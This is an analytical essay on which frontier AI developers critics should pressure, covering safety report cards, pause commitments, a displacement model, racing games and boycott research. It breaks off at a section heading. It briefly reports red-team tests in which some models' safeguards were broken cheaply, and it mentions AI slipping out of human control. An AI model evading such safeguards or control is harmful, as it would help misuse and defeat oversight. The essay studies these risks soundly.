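# Whom should critics of AI companies press hardest: the developers most likely to respond, or the least safe ones?

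## The disagreement and the companies it concerns

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable of their day. The best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Others include Facebook's owner, Meta; Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok; the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai; and Mistral in France. Some people fear that such models could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by slipping out of human control. Many of these people criticise the companies in public to try to change what they do, but they disagree about which companies should get most of the criticism.

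The companies most likely to respond to criticism may not be the least safe ones. Some developers, Anthropic above all, present care about AI risk as part of their identity. These are safety-branded developers, a label that describes what they profess and leaves open how careful they are. Weaker-practice developers are those that outside assessments place well below their peers on testing, disclosure or risk planning, such as xAI, DeepSeek and, by some measures, Meta. Critics who press safety-branded developers are betting on their responsiveness, meaning how much a developer's conduct changes for a given amount of outside criticism. Others press weaker-practice developers because they think so much is wrong there that even a small response would be worth having.

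### The critics and their means

The critics include independent researchers, who read what the companies publish, test their models and assign grades. Watchdog groups check whether companies keep their promises and campaign when they don't. Protesters also march, though not yet in large numbers. About 300 people walked past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in London in February 2026. Employees of rival companies criticize them too, but their motives are harder to judge because they stand to gain when a competitor looks careless.

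Critics ask different things of different companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers, is typical. It recommends that Anthropic restore its earlier promise to pause if its models become too dangerous, that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and submit to independent audit. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and wants the company to build a substantial one. It wants DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a safety policy of any kind. So it mostly asks the leading companies to keep or tighten safety arrangements they already have, and the lowest-ranked companies to start making them. Because the same amount of campaigning would achieve a different kind of change in each case, it is hard to choose between the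 two groups by counting their faults.

Most critics lack the means to press every AI company hard, so they have to choose. Tyler Johnston, the founder of a watchdog group called The Midas Project, described its resources in a 2024 application on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations. Johnston was the only full-time employee. The group had run its first campaigns on less than $25,000 and volunteer help, and its largest institutional grant was $31,000. Some institutional funders had found adversarial work difficult to support because of the legal and reputational risk. Johnston also suspected that companies ignore the threat to their reputation until a campaign reaches a critical mass. That is one campaigner's hunch, and the group had little success to test it on. But if it is right, a small group that divides its effort among nine companies may influence none of them.

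Money has become less scarce in one part of the field. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that political action committees concerned with AI safety had become a major funding force by October 2026. Their main opponent, a committee hostile to AI regulation, had started with more than $100 million. However, these committees spend money on elections to influence legislators, which does little for a group that wants to change a company's conduct directly. Money also can't easily buy credibility. Journalists and company staff will listen to a critic only so many times, and Johnston warned that the work might polarise the staff of AI companies and put them off safety concerns altogether.

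### What the developers have promised

Much of the criticism judges companies by documents they wrote themselves. The most important of these is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, compares the existing frameworks, most of which set conditions that trigger specific responses. The company names a capability threshold, such as the ability to give significant help in making a biological weapon to someone with an ordinary science degree. It tests its models before release, and often during training, to see whether they are approaching the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must protect the model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work) against theft and add safeguards against misuse. If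 those measures fall short, the company must stop developing or deploying the model.

The last link is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if specified safeguards are not in place. Of the twelve frameworks that METR found in December 2025, nine contained conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. xAI's framework had conditions for halting a release but not for halting development. Several leading developers have weakened their pause commitments, either before then or since.

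A system card, or model card, is the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing and safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) distinguish a framework, which commits a company to continuing practices, from a card, which may record only what the company did on one occasion. A critic can therefore fault a framework for promising too little, or fault a card, or the lack of one, because the company has not done what it promised.

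Most of these frameworks go back to an AI summit in Seoul, where the host governments, Britain and South Korea, announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. Under the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and report publicly what its models can and cannot do. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The companies could change their approach later if they explained why in public.

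Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) all signed, and four more companies joined later. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published narrower documents. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. This division differs from the usual one between careful and careless companies. xAI and Meta made the same promise as Anthropic, so critics can quote it back to them, and they can accuse Mistral of not keeping it. DeepSeek made no such promise, so critics must persuade the company or its government from scratch.

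### How far apart the developers are

The fullest comparison is the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. "Existential safety" covers a company's preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The evidence came mainly from public documents and news reports, and a 35-question survey filled some of the gaps for the five companies that answered it.

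Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains that suited their expertise. The institute asked them to judge against absolute standards and let them weigh the indicators as they saw fit. It averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall grade, using the American scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0. The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

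| Developer | Overall, Summer 2026 | Overall, Winter 2025 | Existential safety, Summer 2026 | Safety framework published by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ (2.67) | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ (2.31) | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C (2.08) | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D (1.10) | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D (1.12) | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- (0.98) | F | No |
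| xAI | F (0.65) | D (1.17) | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D (1.02) | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | No |

The clearest gap in the grades is between Google DeepMind and Meta, as it was in the winter. In risk assessment, which covers tests actually carried out, the three leaders each received a C+, while five of the other six companies received an F or D-. But on existential safety no company exceeded a C-, and the highest marks in the published scorecard are D+, for Anthropic and OpenAI. One reviewer complained about companies that market their product as the safer one when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. A critic who thinks the leaders are only marginally safer has less reason to go easy on them.

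Changes in rank should be read with caution. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but xAI, Z.ai and Meta had been within 0.07 points of one another in the winter edition, so almost any change in their scores would have reordered them. xAI's loss of 0.52 points is too large to explain this way. However, DeepSeek lost 0.55 over the same months, and some of the drop may come from changes in the grading. Two of the eight winter reviewers had left, a new one had joined, and the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The Summer 2025 edition, according to the Future of Life Institute, had used six reviewers and covered only seven companies. Small changes in letter grade mean even less. OpenAI's move from C+ to C reflects a drop of 0.03 points, and the institute's own text gives the company a C+ in one place. The institute keeps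 individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how widely the reviewers disagreed.

A deeper limit is that the Index mostly grades what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify company claims and often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. Its survey adds to the problem, because a reply supplies favourable evidence and is itself an indicator. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, and they took the top five places. Replying may also be a sign that a company listens to critics.

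The institute is also a party to the dispute. The Future of Life Institute lists the Index among its projects next to campaigns such as "Protect What's Human", and the winter edition gave creating reputational pressure on companies as one of its aims. One indicator asks whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, a policy position that a careful developer might reject. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several of the reviewers are prominent for their worries about advanced AI. It also reported Mistral's objection that the method penalises its open-weight approach, under which business customers build in the controls they need. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so Mistral cannot withdraw the model or enforce safeguards on it. The objection has some force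 where the Index rewards central control by the developer, but it does not explain why Mistral had published no framework two years after promising one. A separate tracker, described in Whitehead (2026), *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, also ranked open-weight models last for their behaviour as autonomous agents.

The best way to check the Index's ranking is to see whether it holds on a different measure. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, against a median of 18%. (Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored.) Meta, with 21%, finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, with 20%, because its framework describes threat scenarios more explicitly and leaves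 less to discretion. xAI's 16% was only a little below the median, though these scores don't measure whether a company follows its framework.

The research group FAR.AI tested the models directly instead of relying on documents. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make each of four models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Anthropic and OpenAI come out ahead on all three measures, and xAI does poorly on all three. Google DeepMind ranks with the leaders on its overall conduct but with the laggards on how well its safeguards resist attack, so critics who want to press "the worst" developers first need to say which measure they are using.

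### Four answers

Critics who agree on all of this can still disagree about whom to press. Some would press the companies most likely to respond, because a developer that markets itself as safe has staff and customers critics can appeal to and past promises they can cite. Others would press the least safe companies, because a person who wants help with a weapon will go to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. A third group would hold every developer to the same published standard, so that none gains by keeping quiet or loses by having promised more. A fourth would press governments instead, because a law can bind companies that critics can't embarrass. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, leaned toward this view when he blamed the industry's poor winter grades on a lack of regulation, as Fortune (2025) reported.

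## The argument that criticising careful developers helps reckless ones

If critics press the companies most likely to respond, those companies might slow down. A less careful competitor might then build the most powerful systems first, which could leave the world in more danger than if the critics had kept quiet. This is called displacement, and it is the main reason some people who fear AI hesitate to criticise the companies that share their fears.

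### Alexander's case for restraint

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the best-known version of the argument in 2022. Readers kept asking him why people who believe AI could end the world don't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He replied that people worried about AI had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a campaign against these companies would target allies. He also predicted the effects of such a campaign.

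Alexander expected it to do the most damage to the companies most capable of feeling shame. He took these to be the same three, because concern about safety was part of their culture and their staff mixed with the people who would shame them. They would slow down, either because their leaders were persuaded or because their employees complained and quit. The technological lead would then pass to the companies just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, which he thought cared less about safety.

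All this is bad news only if it matters who leads. Alexander thought it did, because OpenAI would probably try whatever half-finished safety methods researchers had by then, even if that took extra time and money, while Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had brushed off warnings about existential risk. He asked whether his readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. He admitted that he had made up both dates. He said the real ones might be 2030 and 2060, and thirty more years of safety research might persuade even the sceptics. He didn't pursue this, but a critic who expects a long delay can accept every earlier step of the argument and still prefer to wait for Facebook. Alexander also included China as an option, with a date of 2048.

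He had another reason for restraint, which would hold even if no rival gained. The companies paid for safety teams, gave them access to the newest models and listened to proposals for common rules. They might stop if the people making the proposals turned against them. AI researchers with no firm view might also come to see safety advocates as enemies.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, quotes a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later than those two would have. On that view displacement is nearly certain but does little harm, because the careful companies would have destroyed the world anyway. Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, worries that sparing one company lets it win, which is the opposite of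 Alexander's worry.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

These disagreements are partly about sizes, and a small model helps to show which sizes matter. Its numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that two developers are competing to build a decisive system. The careful one gets there first with probability *q*, and if it does, it causes a catastrophe with probability *a*. Otherwise its rival gets there first and causes a catastrophe with the higher probability *b*. The total risk is

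*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Criticism makes the careful developer safer, which lowers *a* by *e*. It also slows the developer down, which lowers *q* by *d*. The total risk becomes

(*q* − *d*)(*a* − *e*) + (1 − *q* + *d*)*b*.

Subtracting the old total from the new one shows that criticism reduces the risk only if

*e*(*q* − *d*) > *d*(*b* − *a*).

The left side is the safety improvement multiplied by the chance that the improved developer still leads. The right side is the chance of leading that the developer loses to the rival, multiplied by how much more dangerous the rival is.

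Suppose the careful developer initially has a 60% chance of leading. If it leads, it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the rival would have a 20% chance if it led instead. Criticism lowers the careful developer's 10% to 9%.

| Effect of criticism on the careful developer's chance of leading | Chance that it leads | Its own risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criticism | 60% | 10% | 14.00% |
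| Loses 2 points | 58% | 9% | 13.62% |
| Loses 8 points | 52% | 9% | 14.28% |

The same safety improvement helps if it lowers the developer's chance of leading by 2 percentage points but does harm if it lowers that chance by 8, with the break-even point at about 5.5.

That figure depends heavily on how different the two developers are. If the rival's risk were 11% instead of 20%, the careful developer could lose 30 percentage points, half its chance of leading, before the criticism did net harm. If the rival's risk were 50%, a loss of 1.5 points would be enough. People should therefore worry a lot about displacement if they think the careful company is the one responsible company among reckless ones, but little if they think it is only slightly safer.

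So far the rival hasn't changed. But criticism of one developer can also change the conduct of others, an effect known as spillover. A competitor may copy a test that critics won elsewhere, or tighten its own practices so as not to be the next target. If spillover lowers the rival's risk by *s*, criticism reduces the total risk when

*e*(*q* − *d*) + *s*(1 − *q* + *d*) > *d*(*b* − *a*).

Even a small spillover can cancel the harm. In the harmful case in the table, the rival's risk only has to fall from 20% to about 19.4%. If the rival improves by a full point, as the careful developer does, the total risk falls to 13.8%, and the break-even loss rises from 5.5 points to 10. Spillover could be negative, though, if competitors saw that a reputation for safety had hurt the careful developer and decided not to seek one.

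In the same model, slowing the rival through criticism is a benefit, because the safer company becomes more likely to lead. If critics lower the rival's risk by one point without slowing it at all, the total risk falls from 14% to 13.6%, about as much as in the helpful case above. But criticism may lower the risk by less than a point at a company that has no safety staff and no wish to be thought careful. If it lowers the risk by half a point, the total falls by only 0.2 points, and pressing the careful developer would have done more good as long as that developer lost less than about 3.5 points of its chance of leading. In the model, then, displacement reduces the value of pressing careful developers but doesn't settle which kind of company to press.

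This arithmetic leaves out the benefit of delay, even though Alexander's own example includes four more years, which might allow researchers to make the rival's system safer. It also assumes that whoever builds the decisive system first determines the outcome, which fits a fear of losing control of one very powerful AI much better than a fear of misuse. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, published by FAR.AI, points out that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model". When the risk is misuse, slowing the careful developer does little harm because a more vulnerable model is already available, and for the same reason improving the careful developer does little good unless the improvement spreads.

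### Grace's reply

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, published her reply in December 2022. She thought people had too quickly accepted several reasons for not slowing AI down, including Alexander's point about criticism. Much of her case concerns the word "race". She describes three games in which two players each decide whether to build a dangerous technology, and shows that having a rival is a good reason to build it in only some of the games.

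In an arms race, building weapons uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. A lone builder therefore gains 9 and the other player loses 10, while two builders lose 1 each. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace contrasts this with a suicide race, in which any building destroys everything. Everyone then loses 10, and a builder also loses the unit used to build, so nobody has a reason to build, even if the other player is about to.

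Few people are sure that AI will kill everyone, so she also considers a "safety-or-suicide race". If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed. If it isn't, the players are back in the arms race. Each expected payoff is the average of those in the other two games:

| Payoff to the player choosing the row | Other player builds | Other player passes |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | −6 | −1 |
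| Passes | −10 | 0 |

If both players build, each gets −1 if the world survives and −11 if it doesn't, which averages −6. A player who builds alone gets 9 or −11, for an average of −1. A player who passes while the other builds loses 10 either way, because of the catastrophe or because the other player wins. So each player does best by doing whatever the other does. Both are much better off if both pass than if both build, and when both pass, neither gains by starting to build.

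The best strategy in Grace's game depends on the chance of destruction, which she sets at 50%. With her other payoffs, a player should always build if that chance is below 45%, never build if it is above 90%, and match the other player if it is in between. Grace warns that she made up the numbers, and that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. They are still good enough to show that fear of AI doesn't by itself imply an arms race, which is her purpose. But restraint can be fragile in this game, because at 50% a player does better to build if they think the other has more than a one-in-five chance of building.

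She then gives a more detailed model, in the form of a spreadsheet that readers can alter. Two players, Alice and Bob, divide their effort between capabilities and safety. Alice's chance of winning depends on how much she invests in capabilities relative to Bob, and each player's total safety is their own safety work plus a fraction of the other's. Grace chose settings that sound as though they should favour racing:

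- AI that nobody has aligned with human interests has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future.
- Bob is somewhat less trustworthy than Alice. He has a 5% chance of turning a mediocre future into a terrible one, and a 5% chance of spoiling a good outcome even if his AI is aligned.
- Bob puts everything into capabilities and nothing into safety.
- If Alice does the same, she has a 50% chance of winning. If she puts everything into safety, she has none.
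- Half of Alice's safety work carries over to Bob.

Alice still does best by putting everything into safety. She is then certain to lose, but Bob wins with half of full safety, whereas the winner of a race would have had none. If half of full safety means an even chance that the system is aligned, the chance of doom is 3.5%, compared with 7% if they had raced, whoever won. Bob's worse judgement makes the outcome somewhat worse, but the extra safety more than makes up for it. In the terms of the earlier inequality, the careful player gives up all its chance of leading, but the gap between the players is small and the spillover is very large.

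Grace also responded to Alexander's other reasons. She argued that pressing for caution doesn't betray AI researchers, since many of them think the danger is real and presumably don't want to destroy the world. In surveys, the median machine learning researcher had put the chance of human extinction at 5% to 10%. If AI companies might retaliate, she argued, people should describe that as a risk of punishment, not as a reason why criticism is wrong. And if safety advocates have friendships to protect, people outside their circle can do the criticising.

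She also doubted that restraint by one party is as hopeless as people assume. Societies have held back many valuable technologies out of caution, among them nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering, often without a treaty. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. A shared sense of danger, or just stigma, can coordinate behaviour across countries. She guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would achieve a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. Even a delay of a year or two could be valuable, because safety research would continue and public opinion might change. She leaned towards slowing AI down but could "go either way" on particular measures, and she called her own models flawed.

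### From racing to criticism

Grace's models include developers deciding how fast to go but no critics, so we can't yet use her results to settle Alexander's worry about criticism. We would also need to know how developers respond when critics press them. Alice's choice works because all the effort she takes away from capabilities goes into safety. A criticised company might do the same, but it might also slow down without becoming any safer, or spend the money on lawyers and publicity.

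One would also need to know how much of a careful developer's safety work its rivals would use, and half would be a generous estimate. A published method for testing models or blocking misuse may be easy to copy, but a competitor still has to want it and have a safety team that can apply it. xAI seems to lack such a team.

One developer's restraint may also affect what the others expect. In the safety-or-suicide race, a player who passes while the other builds gets the worst payoff. Public criticism might help by making a company's restraint visible and by persuading its competitors that they will face the same demands, but they have less reason to expect this if critics press only one company. There are also many more than two developers, so an agreement between two of them would leave the others free to carry on. *AI in 2025*, a review of the year published by FAR.AI, describes Google DeepMind,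 OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly overtaking one another, with Grok not far behind.

### Whether criticism slows a company

Anthropic's recent history is closer to what Alexander had in mind than boycotts in other industries, though boycotts offer a longer record of which companies yield to pressure. Anthropic is the developer most open to a charge of failing its own standards, and it has received plenty of criticism. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Substack, recounts that an outside safety grade for the company fell to 1.7 in October 2025. The grade remained public and unchanged while the company's value rose by more than $900 billion. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and replaced it with goals it described as ambitious but nonbinding. The same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

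It is hard to see any slowing there. But a poor grade is much milder than the campaign Alexander imagined, in which employees lose faith and quit, and nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without its critics. The episode is better evidence that *d* is close to zero for mild criticism than for strong criticism. It also suggests that *e* may be close to zero for mild criticism, since the company weakened the promise that critics most wanted it to keep.

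Anthropic justified the change with reasoning much like Alexander's. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their promises to pause alone, and that some of them had made their conduct depend on what competitors do. Any developer that believes it is more careful than a rival can justify dropping any safeguard that takes time by arguing that the rival would otherwise take its place. Critics who accept this argument without asking how far the company would fall behind will excuse almost any decision to weaken a safeguard.

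Governments have slowed developers far more visibly than critics have. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. That summer the White House warned about a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The government responded with export controls that forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks.

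However, the restrictions affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released it publicly on July 9. When a government holds back both the leader and its closest competitor, neither gains much on the other. A campaign against a single company can't protect it in this way from losing ground to its competitors.

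### Whether rivals gained

If displacement were already happening on any scale, Anthropic should have lost ground. Instead, its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) put third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited reports that the company hoped to go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

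Anthropic's growth did slow, but none of the reported causes of its weaker results has anything to do with critics. Revenue rose by 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising by 144% the quarter before, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought under expensive short-term contracts, and also cited $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Nolan noted that price cuts and discounts had also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

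OpenAI is the rival that seems to have benefited. It spent most of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic's sales to businesses, and Forlini cited reports that software engineers were turning to its models after a series of price cuts. So a competitor can take customers from Anthropic quickly, but this one did so by cutting its prices, and its safety grade was the closest to Anthropic's.

Revenue is only a rough guide to who will build the decisive system. It pays for the computing power that training requires, but a company with fewer customers can still have a better model. Axios judged in the summer that Anthropic's models still ranked at the top of most independent benchmarks. It called the company's position arguably the strongest of any AI lab, despite its isolation on military use, regulation and open-weight models, and credited its caution and stubbornness with helping to establish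 its lead. If customers do pay for caution, criticism that makes a company more careful might raise its chance of leading, and *d* would be negative. But this is one news outlet's interpretation, and businesses could have many reasons besides caution for buying Claude.

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* appeared in 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, which many people concerned with AI risk read. It argues that more capable labs improve faster, cautious labs move more slowly, and reckless labs are more dangerous. It also argues that without strong policy work, only the cautious labs will adopt new precautions, so each new safety finding slows them and leaves the reckless labs as they were. The post is about safety research, but its reasoning covers any precaution that companies are free to ignore.

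According to the post, money will widen the gap. Investors who see no need for safety spending will prefer companies that put more into computing power. Cautious companies will also turn down profitable contracts. The post cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, after which federal contractors could not use Anthropic's products. Once AI systems help to build their successors, a small lead could grow quickly. The post concludes that, without accompanying policy, weak safety research would be less dangerous than strong safety research, because weak research would leave careful labs close enough to the front to win by luck or a breakthrough.

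Its author thinks the argument's weakest assumption may be that caution slows a lab down, and lists several ways it could be wrong. Safety testing might become cheap. Reckless companies might suffer failures that set them back further than the precautions would have. Investors might favour safe companies for fear of a public disaster, and business customers might do so to protect their data. The author doubts that investors do, because if they did, they would be paying for more safety research and lobbying for stricter rules.

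The Pentagon dispute supports the post's point about contracts. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic named its conflict with the Trump administration as a risk to investors in its share prospectus. But investment so far has not followed the post's prediction. In May 2026, three months after the blacklisting, Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion, ahead of OpenAI. Investors may have been drawn by its sales rather than its caution, but the caution evidently did not stop them from investing. The post's prediction could still come true if the contest lasts longer or the government punishes refusals more severely.

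### How much safer the careful company is

The model also depends on the gap between *a* and *b*, which nobody has measured. The AI Safety Index scores are not a substitute, because they are not probabilities. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* pointed out, they don't certify how safely a company's models perform in use. Anthropic's score is about four times xAI's, but this doesn't mean xAI is four times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

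The scores can suggest which rivals resemble the leader. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 scores, Anthropic was 0.54 points ahead of OpenAI, 0.88 ahead of Google DeepMind and 1.41 ahead of xAI. By July 2026, its lead had shrunk to 0.38 over OpenAI and 0.65 over Google DeepMind, but had grown to 2.01 over xAI. Changes in the reviewers and indicators may account for some of this. Still, the top three companies look more alike than they did, and xAI looks less like any of them. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a D+ in existential safety, the domain closest to what *a* and *b* stand for.

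The result therefore depends heavily on who would take over. In the two-company model, the rival gains everything the careful developer loses. With several competitors, the added risk depends on the average risk of those that gain, weighted by how much each gains. In the earlier harmful case, criticism lowers the careful developer's chance of leading by 8 percentage points. If three quarters of this goes to a fairly similar company with a 12% risk and the rest to a reckless one with a 20% risk, the average is 14%. Displacement then adds 0.32 points to the total risk, while the safety improvement removes 0.52, so the criticism does more good than harm.

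As of 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the companies best placed to gain if Anthropic slows down, so the harm from displacement is probably smaller than it would be if xAI or DeepSeek stood to gain most. Google DeepMind is the less reassuring of the two, because FAR.AI broke the safeguards on its Gemini model about as easily as those on Grok. The harm would be greater if all three leaders slowed under pressure that xAI and Meta escaped. That is closer to the campaign Alexander described, because he worried about shaming the careful companies as a group.

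## Which companies are targeted and which give way: evidence from other industries

Criticising a careful developer does more good than harm if the developer improves enough, or if its rivals improve along with it. The AI industry is too young for good estimates of either effect, but researchers have spent decades studying campaigns against makers of shoes, coffee, tuna and other products, with data on hundreds of companies.

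### Why responsible companies attract campaigns

*Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) found that American companies with better general reputations were more likely to face boycotts between 1990 and 2005. A good reputation could instead have protected them, if activists had given them the benefit of the doubt. Companies that announced more good works in the six months before a boycott were also more likely to be boycotted. The study used the number of these announcements to measure social responsibility, according to Sharon Gilad's review in the online journal Jotwell.

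King and McDonnell offer two explanations. A company that presents itself as responsible raises people's expectations, so any lapse is more noticeable and does more damage to its image. Activists also want publicity for their cause, and they get more of it by attacking a well-regarded company. Deborah James, who ran the fair-trade campaign at the human rights group Global Exchange, gave a reason like the first in 2002 when she explained why the group had chosen Starbucks. The company's claim to be socially responsible, she said, "opens the door for us to target them". Amer and Bonardi (2023), in *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks*, quote her as an example of how activists think.

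The two explanations imply different targets for AI critics. If raised expectations are the cause, the natural targets are developers that market themselves on safety, because critics can use the gap between what they say and what they do. If the cause is publicity, any famous company would be a suitable target, including Meta or xAI.

Gilad cautioned that announcements may be a poor guide to conduct, so activists may be choosing the companies that talk most about responsibility rather than the ones that behave best. Amer and Bonardi used a better measure, a 0-to-100 score for environmental performance, for the 350 largest companies on the London stock market. Within each industry, activists were 4.1 times as likely to attack a company in the top third as one in the bottom third, and 2.2 times as likely to attack one in the middle third. Larger companies tended to score higher, so size may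 explain part of the gap. Still, the findings seem to justify Gilad's main worry that the worst companies may escape the pressure that could improve them.

Which companies are targeted depends on the tactic. Breitinger and Bonardi (2016), in *Private Politics Daily*, cite an earlier study of 1,944 shareholder resolutions on labour and the environment, in which companies with worse social records received more resolutions. A resolution reaches a company's investors even without press coverage, so the people who file one may have less need of a famous target.

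Breitinger and Bonardi studied everyday criticism of 451 multinationals in the media and on the internet between 2006 and 2009. Such criticism usually comes without a specific demand or threat. It fell mostly on large, visible companies, especially those that sell to consumers or work in controversial industries such as tobacco. It also fell more on companies based in rich countries with strong institutions, where activists have a receptive audience. The researchers had thought that this criticism might catch bad conduct wherever it occurred, but their findings suggest that the amount of criticism a company receives is a poor guide to how much harm it does.

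### When a company gives way

*Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) models an activist campaign and tests the model on American data. In economic models of this kind, an activist makes a costly demand of a company and threatens harm if it refuses. The company does better to yield if it expects the harm to cost more than the concession. The activist has a limited budget, so it looks for a company from which it can win a valuable concession without spending much.

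Other things being equal, activists should prefer to target companies with less cash. As Breitinger and Bonardi describe the argument, a company with plenty of cash can pay lawyers and publicists to resist, so an activist has to spend more to do it the same harm. Lenox and Eesley tested their predictions on 552 environmental campaigns against 273 American companies between 1988 and 2003, and found that activists were less likely to target small and little-known companies. The ideal target would thus be prominent but short of money. Frontier developers are prominent, but one that raises money as easily as Anthropic can afford a long fight.

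The same reasoning suggests that what critics demand matters as much as which company they target. Publishing a document costs a developer very little, so even mild criticism may be enough to make it publish one. Delaying a model could cost the developer billions, and few campaigns can threaten losses that large.

The companies that activists prefer to attack may not be the ones that concede most readily. Brayden King studied American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and, according to the summary in civilresistance.info's *Brayden King*, found that they were more likely to succeed when they drew a lot of media attention, and especially when the company's reputation and sales had already suffered. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change* also reports that he found companies with weak reputations the most susceptible to a boycott. Admired companies may therefore not be the easiest to move,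 because although they have more to lose, a company already in trouble may be less able to withstand further damage.

Most boycotts fail. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) reports that companies conceded to 25% of the boycotts in King's sample and 22.4% of the 210 in its own. Activists choose targets they hope to beat, so they would probably win less often against the companies they passed over.

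### Good works in place of concessions

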